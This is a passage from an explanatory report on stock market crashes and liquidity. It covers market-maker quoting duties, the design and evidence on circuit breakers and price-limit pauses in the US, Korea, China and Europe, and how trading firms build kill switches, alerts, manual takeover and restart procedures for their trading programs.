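The duty looks affordable in small falls. The banks lost roughly €340,000 on market making in the 121 isolated falls, while that business made about €4.9 million for the year after fees. But firms could keep most of this profit without staying for the wider falls. To discourage this, an exchange could make rebates and other privileges depend on what a firm did during sharp falls, not on its average presence over a month. Competition may also help. *Market Liquidity and Competition Among Designated Market Makers* (Bellia, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2025) examined Paris, where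 each stock can have several designated market makers. It found that changes to the contracts narrowed spreads, and that liquidity improved most where competition increased most.

Programs would still do most of the quoting if market makers had a stronger duty to quote. But a firm that loses its privileges for each minute it is absent would have a reason to keep someone on hand who can restart the program after an automatic stop. None of these studies measured whether duties shorten takeover times.

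## How circuit breakers work and whether they help

Exchanges can also deal with a shortage of buyers by using a circuit breaker, which stops everyone from trading for a while. Because the halt applies to all traders, no market maker has to keep buying while its competitors leave. The halt also gives operators time to find out what has happened. But it also stops people who need to sell and would accept the current price.

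### What a rule has to specify

A circuit breaker compares the current price with an earlier one, and the choice of earlier price largely determines which falls it catches. Suppose a share falls 1% a minute for 20 minutes and ends 18% lower. A rule that allows a 10% fall from the previous day's close stops trading in the eleventh minute. A rule that allows a 5% fall from the average price of the last five minutes never stops trading, because that average is only about 2.5% above the current price. The second rule is better at catching sudden moves. If a share has risen 9% by lunchtime and then loses 6% in a second, the second rule stops trading, but the first doesn't because the price is still above the previous day's close.

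A rule must also set how far prices may move, how long a halt lasts, how trading resumes and which venues must comply. The Korean levels below come from UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), and the Hong Kong rule comes from Lee's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026).

| Rule | Earlier price | Permitted move | What happens at the limit |
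|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | Previous close of the S&P 500 | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes at the first two levels, the rest of the day at 20% |
| US limit up-limit down | Average over the last five minutes | 5% either way for most large shares | 15 seconds at the limit, then a five-minute pause |
| Korean market-wide halt | Previous close of the KOSPI index | Falls of 8%, 15% and 20% that last a minute | 20 minutes and a ten-minute auction at the first two levels, the rest of the day at 20% |
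| European volatility auction | Last trade and last auction | Set by each exchange | An auction of a few minutes |
| Hong Kong volatility control | Price five minutes earlier | A set percentage | Trading continues for five minutes within a price band |

### The US market-wide halt

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The current levels date from a 2012 reform. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading only before 3:25 p.m., and each of these levels can do so only once a day.

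The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, describes how a market-wide halt works. From 9:30 a.m., the system that publishes combined US share prices receives the value of the S&P 500 once a second. When the index has fallen 7%, the system alerts every exchange, and each exchange halts the securities listed on it. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges hold reopening auctions. Other venues resume trading a share only after its listing exchange has reopened it.

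The rule uses an index because a brief shortage of buyers or sellers can distort the price of a single product. In December 2020, the SPY fund jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. The index can be inaccurate when the market opens if it uses the previous day's prices for shares that have not yet traded. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted shares, and four open 8% lower while the other six have not yet traded. The index shows a fall of 3.2%, even if all ten are really worth 8% less. After a chaotic opening on 24 August 2015, the index's publisher began to use prices from all exchanges, which reduces this problem.

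When the SEC made the rule permanent in 2022, it approved requirements that exchanges take part in industry-wide tests and submit an analysis after any halt.

### A $100 share at its limit

Limit up-limit down prevents trades in a single US share outside a price band, and adds a pause for cases in which the share's value really has changed. The exchanges proposed the plan in 2011, as the SEC (2026) recounts in an order that extended it to overnight trading. For a large share that has traded at an average of $100 over the last five minutes, it works as follows:

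1. The bands are $95 and $105.
2. Sellers lower their best offer to $95. This starts a limit state, in which people can still trade at $95 but not below.
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues.
4. Otherwise, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, and every venue stops trading the share.
5. The listing exchange collects orders for an auction. At first it will not reopen the share below $90.25, which is 5% below the lower band. If the orders would produce a lower price, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the limit to $85.50.

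A fall from $95 to $88 therefore takes at least ten minutes and 15 seconds. The operator in the earlier example, who needs 115 seconds to take over, can't prevent the pause but can be ready well before it ends.

Smaller companies' shares usually have 10% price bands, and some bands double in width near the close. Pauses are much more common in a crisis than in calm markets. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (2020) reported that 1.4% of shares listed on the NYSE and Nasdaq were paused in January 2020 and more than 28% in March. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* concluded that the bands needed no further adjustment.

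### Pauses at CME and in Europe

CME has two kinds of very short pause. Stop logic pauses trading when stop-loss orders would trigger one another, as it did for five seconds in the E-mini in 2010. Velocity logic pauses trading when the price moves too far within a set time, whatever the cause, so it can also interrupt a fall caused by ordinary orders in a thin order book.

Other CME controls act before a pause is necessary. Duffy told Congress that in 2010 CME rejected any E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts and gave each market order a price limit three points from the best price. If the best bid was 1,060, a market order to sell could trade down to 1,057, and any contracts left over became an ordinary offer at 1,057. The seller had to wait to sell the rest, but the order could not push the price below 1,057.

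Many European exchanges check the price before each trade. Suppose a share last traded at €50 and the exchange allows a 3% move. An order that would trade at €48.40 does not execute, and the exchange switches to an auction. The auction often ends at a random time, so traders can't safely wait until the last moment to place or cancel an order. Europe has no common halt tied to an index, but EU law requires exchanges that are important for a security's liquidity to notify their regulator of a halt, so that regulators can coordinate a response.

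### What the time is worth

After the 2010 crash, CFTC and SEC staff wanted trading pauses to give both manual and automated sources of liquidity time to respond. A five-second pause can be long enough for a program to respond, but it is too short for a person.

Longer halts let people do work that isn't automated. *Critical Market Crashes* mentions that brokers get time to contact clients, take new instructions and collect more margin (the money that clients put up against possible losses). Operators can check data, find a manager to approve a restart and calculate how much the firm can afford to lose.

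Even so, a halt gives people too little time to replace a program by hand. In the earlier example, a trader needs 115 seconds to enter a first quote and 20 seconds for each further one, so one trader can prepare ten quotes in a five-minute pause and 40 in a 15-minute halt. At a firm that normally covers 3,000 securities, ten traders could prepare 100 quotes in the pause or 400 in the halt, enough for about 3% or 13% of the securities. For most firms, the best use of a halt is to decide whether to restart the program.

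If a trading program has stopped because a price may be wrong, an official halt confirms that the exchange has also detected the move, and an auction then sets a new price from many orders. The auction also protects slower traders because everyone trades at the same moment and at one price, so being a millisecond faster is worth much less.

### Why the reopening matters as much as the halt

Suppose an investor wants to sell 1,000 shares at any price, and the order book contains bids for 300 shares at $94, 200 at $90 and 500 at $80. In continuous trading, the investor receives $86,200, an average of $86.20 a share. If the exchange instead halts trading first, and buyers use the time to add bids for 700 shares at $93, an auction can sell all 1,000 shares at $93, so the investor receives $93,000.

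If no new buyers arrive, though, the auction is worse for the investor than continuous trading. The price must be $80 to sell all the shares, and every buyer pays that price, so the investor receives only $80,000. A halt helps only if it attracts buyers, so many exchanges limit how far the auction price may move and extend the halt if the orders do not balance.

The March 2020 halts provide some evidence that price limits on reopening auctions help. NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX, which list many exchange-traded funds, extended the auction when the price fell outside a permitted range, while Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without this protection were more likely to hit a limit up-limit down band soon after reopening, though this may be partly because the exchanges list different funds. Nasdaq has since adopted similar limits.

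Exchanges also differ in when they accept orders. In Korea, traders can cancel orders during the 20-minute halt but can't enter new ones until the auction. In the United States, some exchanges accept new orders throughout a halt. Early orders show buyers how much is for sale, but they can mislead because traders may cancel them before the auction. Trading firms told the MWCB Working Group that such differences caused some confusion at the first halt of March 2020 and less at later ones.

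### The magnet effect

The main theoretical objection to circuit breakers is that people who expect a halt will rush to sell before it starts. Suppose an investor plans to sell today, and selling immediately instead of gradually costs an extra 0.5%. If being unable to sell during a halt would cost 5% on average, the investor does better to sell immediately once the chance of a halt exceeds 10%. The sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next investor a reason to sell. This is called the magnet effect, and it resembles the chain reaction among market makers in the ten-firm example.

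Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this behaviour in 1994. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reports that a magnet effect tends to appear in models that follow prices close to a threshold, and that most theorists consider halts harmful because they delay the incorporation of information into prices. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein made the main argument for halts in 1991. In a crash, some buyers stay away because they don't know what price they will get when their orders execute. Showing them the order imbalance and a likely price during a halt can bring them back.

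Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled investors who trade to share risk and tested the results on E-mini data from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the investors in the model fear being stuck with their shares while news arrives, so they sell before the halt. The price must then fall to attract others who will hold the shares through it. In the data, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the threshold. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold, and further falls became more likely.

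This fits the model, but volatility also rises in falling markets that have no circuit breaker. The two causes are hard to separate because a large fall from the previous close also brings the market closer to its limit. A good test would compare equal falls under different thresholds, but there have been few suitable cases. The S&P 500 had fallen 7% below its previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and the MWCB Working Group's report.

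Single shares reach price limits much more often, but studies disagree about whether those limits have a magnet effect. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus in earlier research, which had reported a magnet effect in Korean shares but prices tending to reverse in US Treasury bond futures. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect in China. So the magnet effect is probably real in some markets, but not a general consequence of price limits.

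### China's four days, and October 1997

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the first day, the fall reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market was open for less than a quarter of an hour that day. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

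*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market, delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) finds that the pull of individual shares' upper price limits grew six-fold as the index approached a market-wide halt. That result comes from a small group of shares that were rising during a collapse, so it is weak evidence about why others were selling.

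The spacing of the levels may be the better explanation. After the first halt, the index had to fall only another 2.1% before the market closed for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had a reason to do so at once. The first US market-wide halts had the same weakness. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.5%. The next level was only about 2.7% lower. The Dow reached it 24 minutes after reopening, and trading ended for the day. SEC staff later thought that setting the levels so low and so close together might have added to the selling.

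Under the current US rule, the index must fall another 14% after the first halt before the market closes for the day, compared with 13% in Korea. Neither market has repeated the Chinese or 1997 pattern. Those two failures, though few, are a good reason to set the thresholds for a short halt and a closure far apart.

The Chinese threshold was also low for such a volatile market. A 5% fall is five times the usual move for an index that typically moves 1% a day, but only twice the usual move for one that typically moves 2.5%. In the second case, a fall that large would happen on almost six days a year if returns followed a normal distribution. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the Chen study, told Vereckey that more volatile markets should have wider thresholds.

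Chen would also prefer regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect, and *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models halts that begin when liquidity is too low. However, a trigger based on visible depth might have stopped E-mini trading in April 2025, when most of the depth disappeared but the market kept working. A price limit is also easier to predict than a depth limit. This encourages traders to sell early, but it lets operators prepare.

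### When pauses spread: 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the opening, after a large fall in China. The market-wide halt did not trigger, but in its study of that morning the SEC counted 1,278 limit up-limit down pauses in 471 funds and shares. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds. When some of the shares that a fund owns have not opened or are paused, the fund's market makers cannot value the fund reliably or hedge fully, so they widen their quotes or withdraw. The fund's price may then reach a limit band, and trading in the fund may pause too.

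The way the exchanges set the bands at the opening made this worse. If a fund opened without a trade, the reference price was the midpoint of its first buy and sell quotes. Suppose a fund that closed at $52 is now worth $50, but its first quotes are $30 and $50, so the reference price is $40. With the 10% bands that then applied early in the day, nobody could pay more than $44, so the price could not recover to $50 without a pause.

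The exchanges later started using the previous closing price in such cases. In the example, the reference price becomes $52 and the 5% bands run from $49.40 to $54.60, so the fund can trade at its real value. In 2020 the exchanges also removed the double-width bands at the opening.

That morning is strong evidence against treating each security as if it traded alone, but weaker evidence against pauses in general, because funds also fell to absurd prices in May 2010, when no such pauses existed.

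### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) halted trading four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread, each time at the 7% level. The times and prices come from the MWCB Working Group.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | About −12% |
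| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked well operationally. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January. The five most active firms generally had a larger share of trading in the reopening auctions than in the opening ones, so the restart depended on a few firms coming back.

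Shares reopened fastest on 18 March. The MWCB Working Group suggests that practice and having all shares trading before the halt both helped. Drivers in the takeover experiments also improved with practice. This supports the group's proposal that more trading firms take part in a test each year.

It is harder to judge whether the halts calmed the market, because a halt begins at one of the most volatile moments of the year and the next hour would probably be calmer anyway. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts did calm the market, because quotes became less volatile after reopening. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, reached a similar conclusion.

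*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared affected shares with a control group. It found that spreads and volatility rose immediately after reopening, but trading volume also increased and investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. This is fairly good evidence that the halts brought in buyers, as Greenwald and Stein's argument predicts. Finding a control group is difficult, though, because the halts stopped every US share at once.

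The MWCB Working Group also denied that there had been a magnet effect, noting that the index fell 6.1% on 11 March without going on to 7%, and that on the other days it settled at levels unrelated to the 7% and 13% thresholds. This evidence is weak because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving almost no earlier trading to study. Only the 18 March halt came after a longer decline, with prices sliding for more than two hours.

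Some of that day's data support the critics. In the minutes before the halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to its January level for most groups of securities. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning in March 2020 and thought it would probably have coped without the halts. Defenders can reply that a 15-minute halt does little harm and protects against a repeat of May 2010. The halts in March 2020 do seem to have done little harm, but those four days can't show how well halts work in a real breakdown.

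### Korea and Thailand in 2026

South Korea has since had many more halts. Its main share market had halted trading five times that year and 11 times in its history by 26 June 2026, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the tenth halt of the year came at 9:03 a.m. on 6 November.

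Prices did not always move in the same direction after these halts. On 9 March, the KOSPI had trimmed its loss to 6.5% by 2:30 p.m., four hours after the halt began, according to The Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker* (2026). On 15 October it closed 7.6% down, a slightly smaller loss than the 8% that had triggered the halt. But on 23 June the loss grew to nearly 10% shortly after trading resumed, as DSIJ's *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes* (2026) reported, and on 28 July the index closed 10.8% down. A halt is therefore a poor signal that prices have reached their low, but it has still worked if it gives buyers time to reach a fair price, even a lower one.

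Korea also has a rule that restricts program trading while people continue to trade. This "sidecar" begins when futures on the main index stay at least 5% above or below the previous close for one minute. The exchange then suspends program-trading orders in the direction of the move for five minutes, while other share orders and futures trading continue. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) reports that the main market had recorded 49 sidecars in 2026 by late September, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008.

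Critics cited by Lee argue that traders hurry to place orders before the suspension, and that suspended orders then arrive together and move prices again. On both 28 and 29 July, a morning sidecar did not prevent a full halt later in the day. Shin Se-don, an economist, replied that the market had overheated and some fall was inevitable. UA.News' *South Korea’s Kospi falls 8%; halts triggered on Kospi and Kosdaq* reports that on 15 October the sidecar began at 9:07 a.m. and the full halt at 12:38 p.m. That gap of about three and a half hours also makes it hard to blame the sidecar for what followed.

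Only eight full halts had occurred by late September, so at least 41 of the 49 sidecars did not lead to one. This is weak evidence that sidecars prevent halts, because some followed rising prices, which can't cause a full halt, and many of the falls might have stopped by themselves. A sidecar also ends without the auction that collects buyers in a full halt. The United States abolished its own sidecars in 1999.

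Thailand's stock exchange went further on 4 March 2026 by asking its members not to send orders from automatic trading programs between the reopening after a halt and the close, MGR Online (2026) reported. The exchange had stopped trading in shares, index futures, index options and single-stock futures at 12:18 p.m., after its main index fell 8.01%. The halt lasted until the lunch break at 12:30, and trading was due to resume at the normal time in the afternoon.

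This request left the restart to people for the rest of the day. It could have prevented programs from selling in response to one another, but it could also have removed programs that were willing to buy. The announcement came before the reopening, so it contains no evidence of which effect was larger. A fair test would compare spreads and depth that afternoon with those on an equally volatile afternoon when programs could trade. Korean shares also had a market-wide halt that day, so comparing the two markets might be a start. MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026) describes the KOSPI's fall that day as the largest one-day fall in its history.

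### When linked venues keep trading

A halt on one venue can send sellers to another. Subrahmanyam's 1994 model predicts this, and some people thought the NYSE's slower trading had this effect in 2010. US shares now have common rules for halts, but in March 2020 coordinating those halts with futures still depended on people. CME does not receive the automatic message that stops share trading, so its staff joined a conference call that the NYSE opened before each halt, listened for the announcement and then stopped futures trading by hand.

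This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts in those gaps. CME cancelled none of them, while US options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts. The delay at CME did little visible harm, but it shows how long people take to respond under good conditions, since the staff were expecting the halt, were already on the call and had only one decision to carry out.

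Trading halts are harder to coordinate across borders. Funds listed in the United States that own Korean shares may keep trading while the Seoul market is closed, and UA.News notes that their prices can drift from the value of those shares. Contracts on SK Hynix also traded on a crypto exchange during the Korean halts in July. Trading on such venues can spread panic, but it can also provide a price at which the halted market can reopen.

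US exchanges now use futures for this purpose. On three of the March 2020 mornings, E-mini futures had fallen to their 5% overnight limit before the share market opened, so traders could not see how much further prices would have fallen. The trading firm Optiver, in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, argues that halts outside normal hours make it harder to hedge and to find the right price. Optiver has an interest in being able to trade, but the exchanges' group agreed about the 5% limit. Since October 2020 CME has used a 7% overnight limit, with a shorter-term limit of 3.5%. It also reopens share-index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, which gives traders five minutes of futures prices before shares resume trading.

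Longer trading hours will create another gap, because the overnight price bands will be wide. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to start trading shares overnight on 6 December 2026, from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. Eastern time. According to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026), the bands are based on the official closing price and the last price at 7:30 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If those prices are $100 and $104, the share can trade between $80 and $124.80. A share could fall 19% at 3:00 a.m. without reaching its band, so only the trading firms' own limits could stop trading earlier. The exchanges plan to replace these temporary bands once they have data on overnight trading. According to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), SEC staff found that overnight trading on existing venues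 was only about 0.9% of US share volume but had more than quadrupled in a year.

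## How firms design the stop, the handover and the restart

A trading firm can stop all or just part of its own program long before an exchange halts the market. The firm then has to find out what positions it holds, reduce any remaining risk, perhaps trade by hand, and decide when to restart the program.

### Cutting back before stopping

Consider a market maker whose program quotes 3,000 shares. For a $20 share, its limits might look like this:

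| Price move in one minute | Size on each side | Spread | Who restores normal quoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 1,000 shares | 2 cents | – |
| 1% | 500 shares | 4 cents | The program |
| 2% | 100 shares | 10 cents | The program |
| 4% | None | – | The operator |

A firm with a single limit at 2% would withdraw at that point, while this one still bids for 100 shares. If it buys them and the price drops another 40 cents, it loses $40, compared with $400 at its normal size. Across all 3,000 stocks, the loss would be $120,000 instead of $1.2 million. The saving disappears if the program replaces every bid as soon as it is filled, so the firm also needs a limit on its total purchases.

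ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, lists a similar range of responses to an alert. A firm can restrict an algorithm in one security, in one market or for one client, or stop it everywhere. It can also cancel orders, withdraw from the market or use the kill switch.

Tight limits catch faults early but also stop healthy programs more often. Suppose a 1% limit causes 50 unnecessary stops a year and a 2% limit causes five. Each unnecessary stop costs the firm $2,000 in missed profit and other traders $20,000 in worse prices. A real fault occurs every two years and costs the firm $1 million under the tight limit or $2 million under the loose one. The firm then loses $600,000 a year with the tight limit and about $1 million with the loose one, so it chooses the tight limit. But when other traders' losses are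 included, the tight limit costs $1.6 million a year and the loose one about $1.1 million.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every venue. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. The article on kill switches covers only cancellation, and a faulty program could send new orders a moment later, so a separate article requires arrangements for shutting the program down.

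Cancelling orders takes time. The firm in the example has 6,000 orders in the market, a buy order and a sell order in each stock. If it can send 1,000 messages a second, cancelling them one by one takes six seconds. A single message that cancels everything is faster, but other traders may still trade against some of the orders before it arrives. An operator who checks the firm's position just after pressing the switch may therefore see an out-of-date figure.

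The kill switch also leaves the firm's positions open. Say the firm owns $4 million of shares, has sold $2.5 million of index futures as a hedge, and has orders in the market to sell another $1.5 million. The switch cancels those orders. If prices then fall by 4%, the firm loses $60,000 on the unhedged $1.5 million.

In its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), a consultation on possible new rules, the CFTC asked how kill switches could exempt orders that reduce risk. One option is a second setting that allows only orders that bring a position closer to zero. This setting needs a correct record of the position, but the fault that led to the stop may have corrupted the firm's own record. A safer source is a drop copy, a separate feed in which the exchange reports the firm's orders and trades.

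EU law requires firms to have a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions, and a way to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions, but it lets them choose the method.

### What the alert should show

EU firms' monitoring systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. That is short compared with the 115-second takeover in the earlier example. But a runaway program trading at Knight Capital's average pace would make about 7,500 trades and lose more than $800,000 in five seconds, so alerts can't replace automatic limits.

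The five-second rule covers only the alert, not the response. It also doesn't help if the software fails to recognise the event, as happened at Citigroup in 2021. The regulation requires an alert when an algorithm triggers an exchange's circuit breaker, but otherwise says little about what alerts should contain. For a program that has stopped, the operator would need at least:

- the limit that caused the stop, and the value that breached it
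- a price from a source the program does not use
- the firm's position, the unhedged part of it, and any orders that the exchange has not confirmed as cancelled
- any halts in the security or in the market the firm uses for hedging
- the name of the person who can approve a restart.

If a market-wide fall causes the system to stop quoting 2,000 stocks, the operator needs one alert giving the number of stocks affected, not 2,000 separate alerts. This list is based on past incidents rather than experiments with traders.

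### Who has authority

Under EU law, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader must monitor the algorithm in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for the risk role. It also rules out the IT department, which lacks the power to challenge a trader. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill switch or be able at any time to reach someone who does. Firms must also test their emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

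In 2013 the CFTC believed that most firms had people watching their programs, but was unsure whether they had enough training and authority to intervene. It also described a kill switch that would keep a firm out of the market until authorised people at both the firm and the exchange had approved its return. Requiring two approvals makes a hasty restart less likely but takes longer. If each approver is available within a minute 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are available within a minute only 81% of the time.

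The US market access rule is less specific. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), which introduced the rule as Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to limit their financial exposure. The rule sets no deadline for alerts and does not mention kill switches or restarts. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's annual certificate in its guidance, *Market Access Rule*. US firms therefore have more freedom to design their own procedures but less guidance on what regulators will consider adequate.

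### Trading by hand from a ranked list

Traders should usually reduce the leftover risk before they quote anything. After that, they need a list of the securities that deserve their limited time. Suppose a trader can revise ten quotes a minute, and the firm has estimated how much it gains by staying in each of five shares:

| Share | Revisions needed per minute | Gain per minute | Gain per revision |
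|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | $6,000 | $750 |
| B | 5 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| C | 2 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| D | 2 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| E | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

A trader who starts with the largest gain takes A, then has time only for C, and makes $9,000 a minute. If the trader ranks by gain per revision instead, they choose E, C, D and B, which also take ten revisions but bring in $12,400. The firm has to update the list as its positions change. If it aims to help the market, it should give more weight to shares in which few other firms quote.

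Manual orders may pass through weaker checks. ESMA notes that the EU's detailed rules on checking orders apply only to algorithmic trading, so firms need not apply them to manual orders. ESMA still expects suitable controls, such as limits on order size and price. Without them, a person who takes over from a program would trade under looser limits just when mistakes become more likely.

Those checks can be hard or soft. A trader can override a soft block but cannot get past a hard one, even by splitting the order into smaller pieces. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order details again. In 2022, Citigroup's trader was able to dismiss hundreds of warnings in a single pop-up.

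Hard blocks can also prevent justified orders during a crash. If a firm's price limit is 10% from the last trade, a trader cannot bid 12% below the last trade, even if that is the highest price the firm can justify. EU law allows an exception for a specific trade if the risk function checks it and a designated person authorises it, but this could take longer than the crash. A firm could instead approve a set of crisis limits in advance, with a wider price range but much smaller orders.

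### Checks before a restart

Before restarting, the firm should compare its own records with those of its exchanges and brokers. EU law requires firms to do this in real time when the exchanges and brokers provide the information in real time.

Suppose the program's record shows that it bought 50,000 shares and sold 38,000, so the firm appears to own 12,000. The exchange's record shows that it bought 53,000, because some trades took place while the program was stopping. The exchange then cancels purchases of 5,000 shares as clearly erroneous, which leaves the firm with 10,000. If the program restarts with the old figure and sells 12,000 shares, the firm will have sold 2,000 that it doesn't own.

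The CFTC asked in 2013 whether exchanges should prefer changing a trade's price to cancelling it, and whether they should have to decide within a set time. If the exchange in the example had only changed the price, the firm would have known that it owned 15,000 shares, even before it knew what they had cost.

### Automatic or manual restart

A program that restarts itself returns quickly but may resume a fault. The better choice depends on how likely the fault is. Let p be the probability that the firm's own fault caused the stop, c the probability that a person would find it, and L the loss from restarting with the fault. If staying out costs d per minute and a human check takes t minutes longer than an automatic restart, the automatic restart is cheaper when:

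p × c × L < d × t

With c = 0.9, L = $5 million, d = $10,000 and t = 10, the automatic restart is better only if p is below about 2.2%. The firm can therefore choose the type of restart according to what caused the stop:

| Cause of the stop | Suitable restart |
|---|---|
| Sharp price move that a second source confirms | Automatic, with small orders |
| Late data that have returned to normal | Automatic, after a period of stable data |
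| Loss or position limit | After a risk manager approves |
| Too many repeated trades | After a designated member of staff approves |
| Position that differs from the exchange's record | Manual, after correction |
| Kill switch | Manual, after someone has found the fault |

Firms can use their own judgement on most of this table, but EU law requires the approval for repeated trades. A firm must count how often a strategy has run and disable the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This forces a person to check the program regularly, but the checks come faster in a crisis. A program that normally makes ten trades a minute and has a limit of 1,000 needs a check every 100 minutes. If trading rises tenfold, it needs one every ten minutes, when its operators are busiest.

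Restarting in stages limits the loss from a fault that the checks missed. If a fault would cost $10 million a minute at normal trading size, it would cost $1 million a minute at a tenth of that size. The firm can then increase the size and the number of securities as long as its positions and trades match the exchange's records. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes firms that introduced new algorithms similarly, with small, closely supervised pilot trades. But a small restart can't reveal a fault that appears only under a heavy load.

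### When firms return at different times

A cautious restart can be sensible for one firm and still delay the recovery of the market. Suppose that all ten market makers in the earlier example, whose thresholds run from 0.50% to 0.95%, have stopped, and that net selling has since fallen from 500 shares to 300. If all ten returned at once, the price would move only 0.30% and they would all stay. But suppose they return one at a time, starting with the most tolerant:

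| Firms in the market | Price move | Lowest threshold among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | 0.95% | It stops again |
| 2 | 1.50% | 0.90% | Both stop again |
| 3 | 1.00% | 0.85% | All three stop again |
| 4 | 0.75% | 0.80% | All four stay |

The market recovers only if four firms are in it at the same time. If firms return one at a time, two minutes apart, and each leaves after one minute, no two overlap and the market doesn't recover. For four to overlap, the first has to stay for six minutes, and for most of that time prices move more than its own rules allow. Once four are present, the other six can join one by one and stay.

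Small orders make it harder for firms to return to the market and stay. If all ten firms return at a tenth of their normal size, they supply only as much liquidity as one firm normally does, and the price again moves 3%. Even if they return at the same moment, they need to quote more than 60% of their normal size to stay.

A reopening auction helps because it brings the firms back at the same time. A firm could also restart with a wider price threshold but a strict limit on how much it may buy, so that it tolerates volatile prices without risking a large loss.

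The example again leaves out investors who buy because prices are low. The market recovered after the sterling crash of 2016 even though BIS found that firms also returned at different times, some starting with their algorithms and others with voice trading.

### What quoting duties require

EU quoting duties give market makers little reason to return quickly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2017) requires firms that regularly make markets by algorithm to sign an agreement with the trading venue. Under the agreement, the firm must quote competitive buy and sell prices, in similar sizes, for at least half of each day's continuous trading. In a trading day of eight and a half hours, a firm could be absent for four hours and 15 minutes and still comply. An absence of 30 minutes, the longest in the sterling crash, would use less than an eighth of that allowance.

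The duty also lapses in exceptional circumstances. Some affect the whole market, such as war, a serious fault at the venue, or price swings extreme enough to trigger volatility controls in most of the securities in a trading segment. Others affect a single firm, such as a faulty data feed or a problem with capital, margin or access to clearing that prevents prudent risk management. An integrity pause caused by a faulty feed could therefore qualify. Scheduled news or a sharp move in one share would not qualify.

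Venues must announce most exceptional circumstances and publish their procedures for returning to normal. They don't have to announce one firm's technical problem, so other traders may not find out why its quotes have disappeared.

The regulation's incentives may do more than its minimum hours to bring firms back. For liquid shares and some related products, venues must offer market makers incentives for quoting in stressed conditions, and they must treat the resumption of trading after a volatility interruption as stressed. This rewards firms for quoting when it matters most that they return together. But each venue sets the size of the reward, which may be too small to cover the extra risk.

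### What exchanges can do

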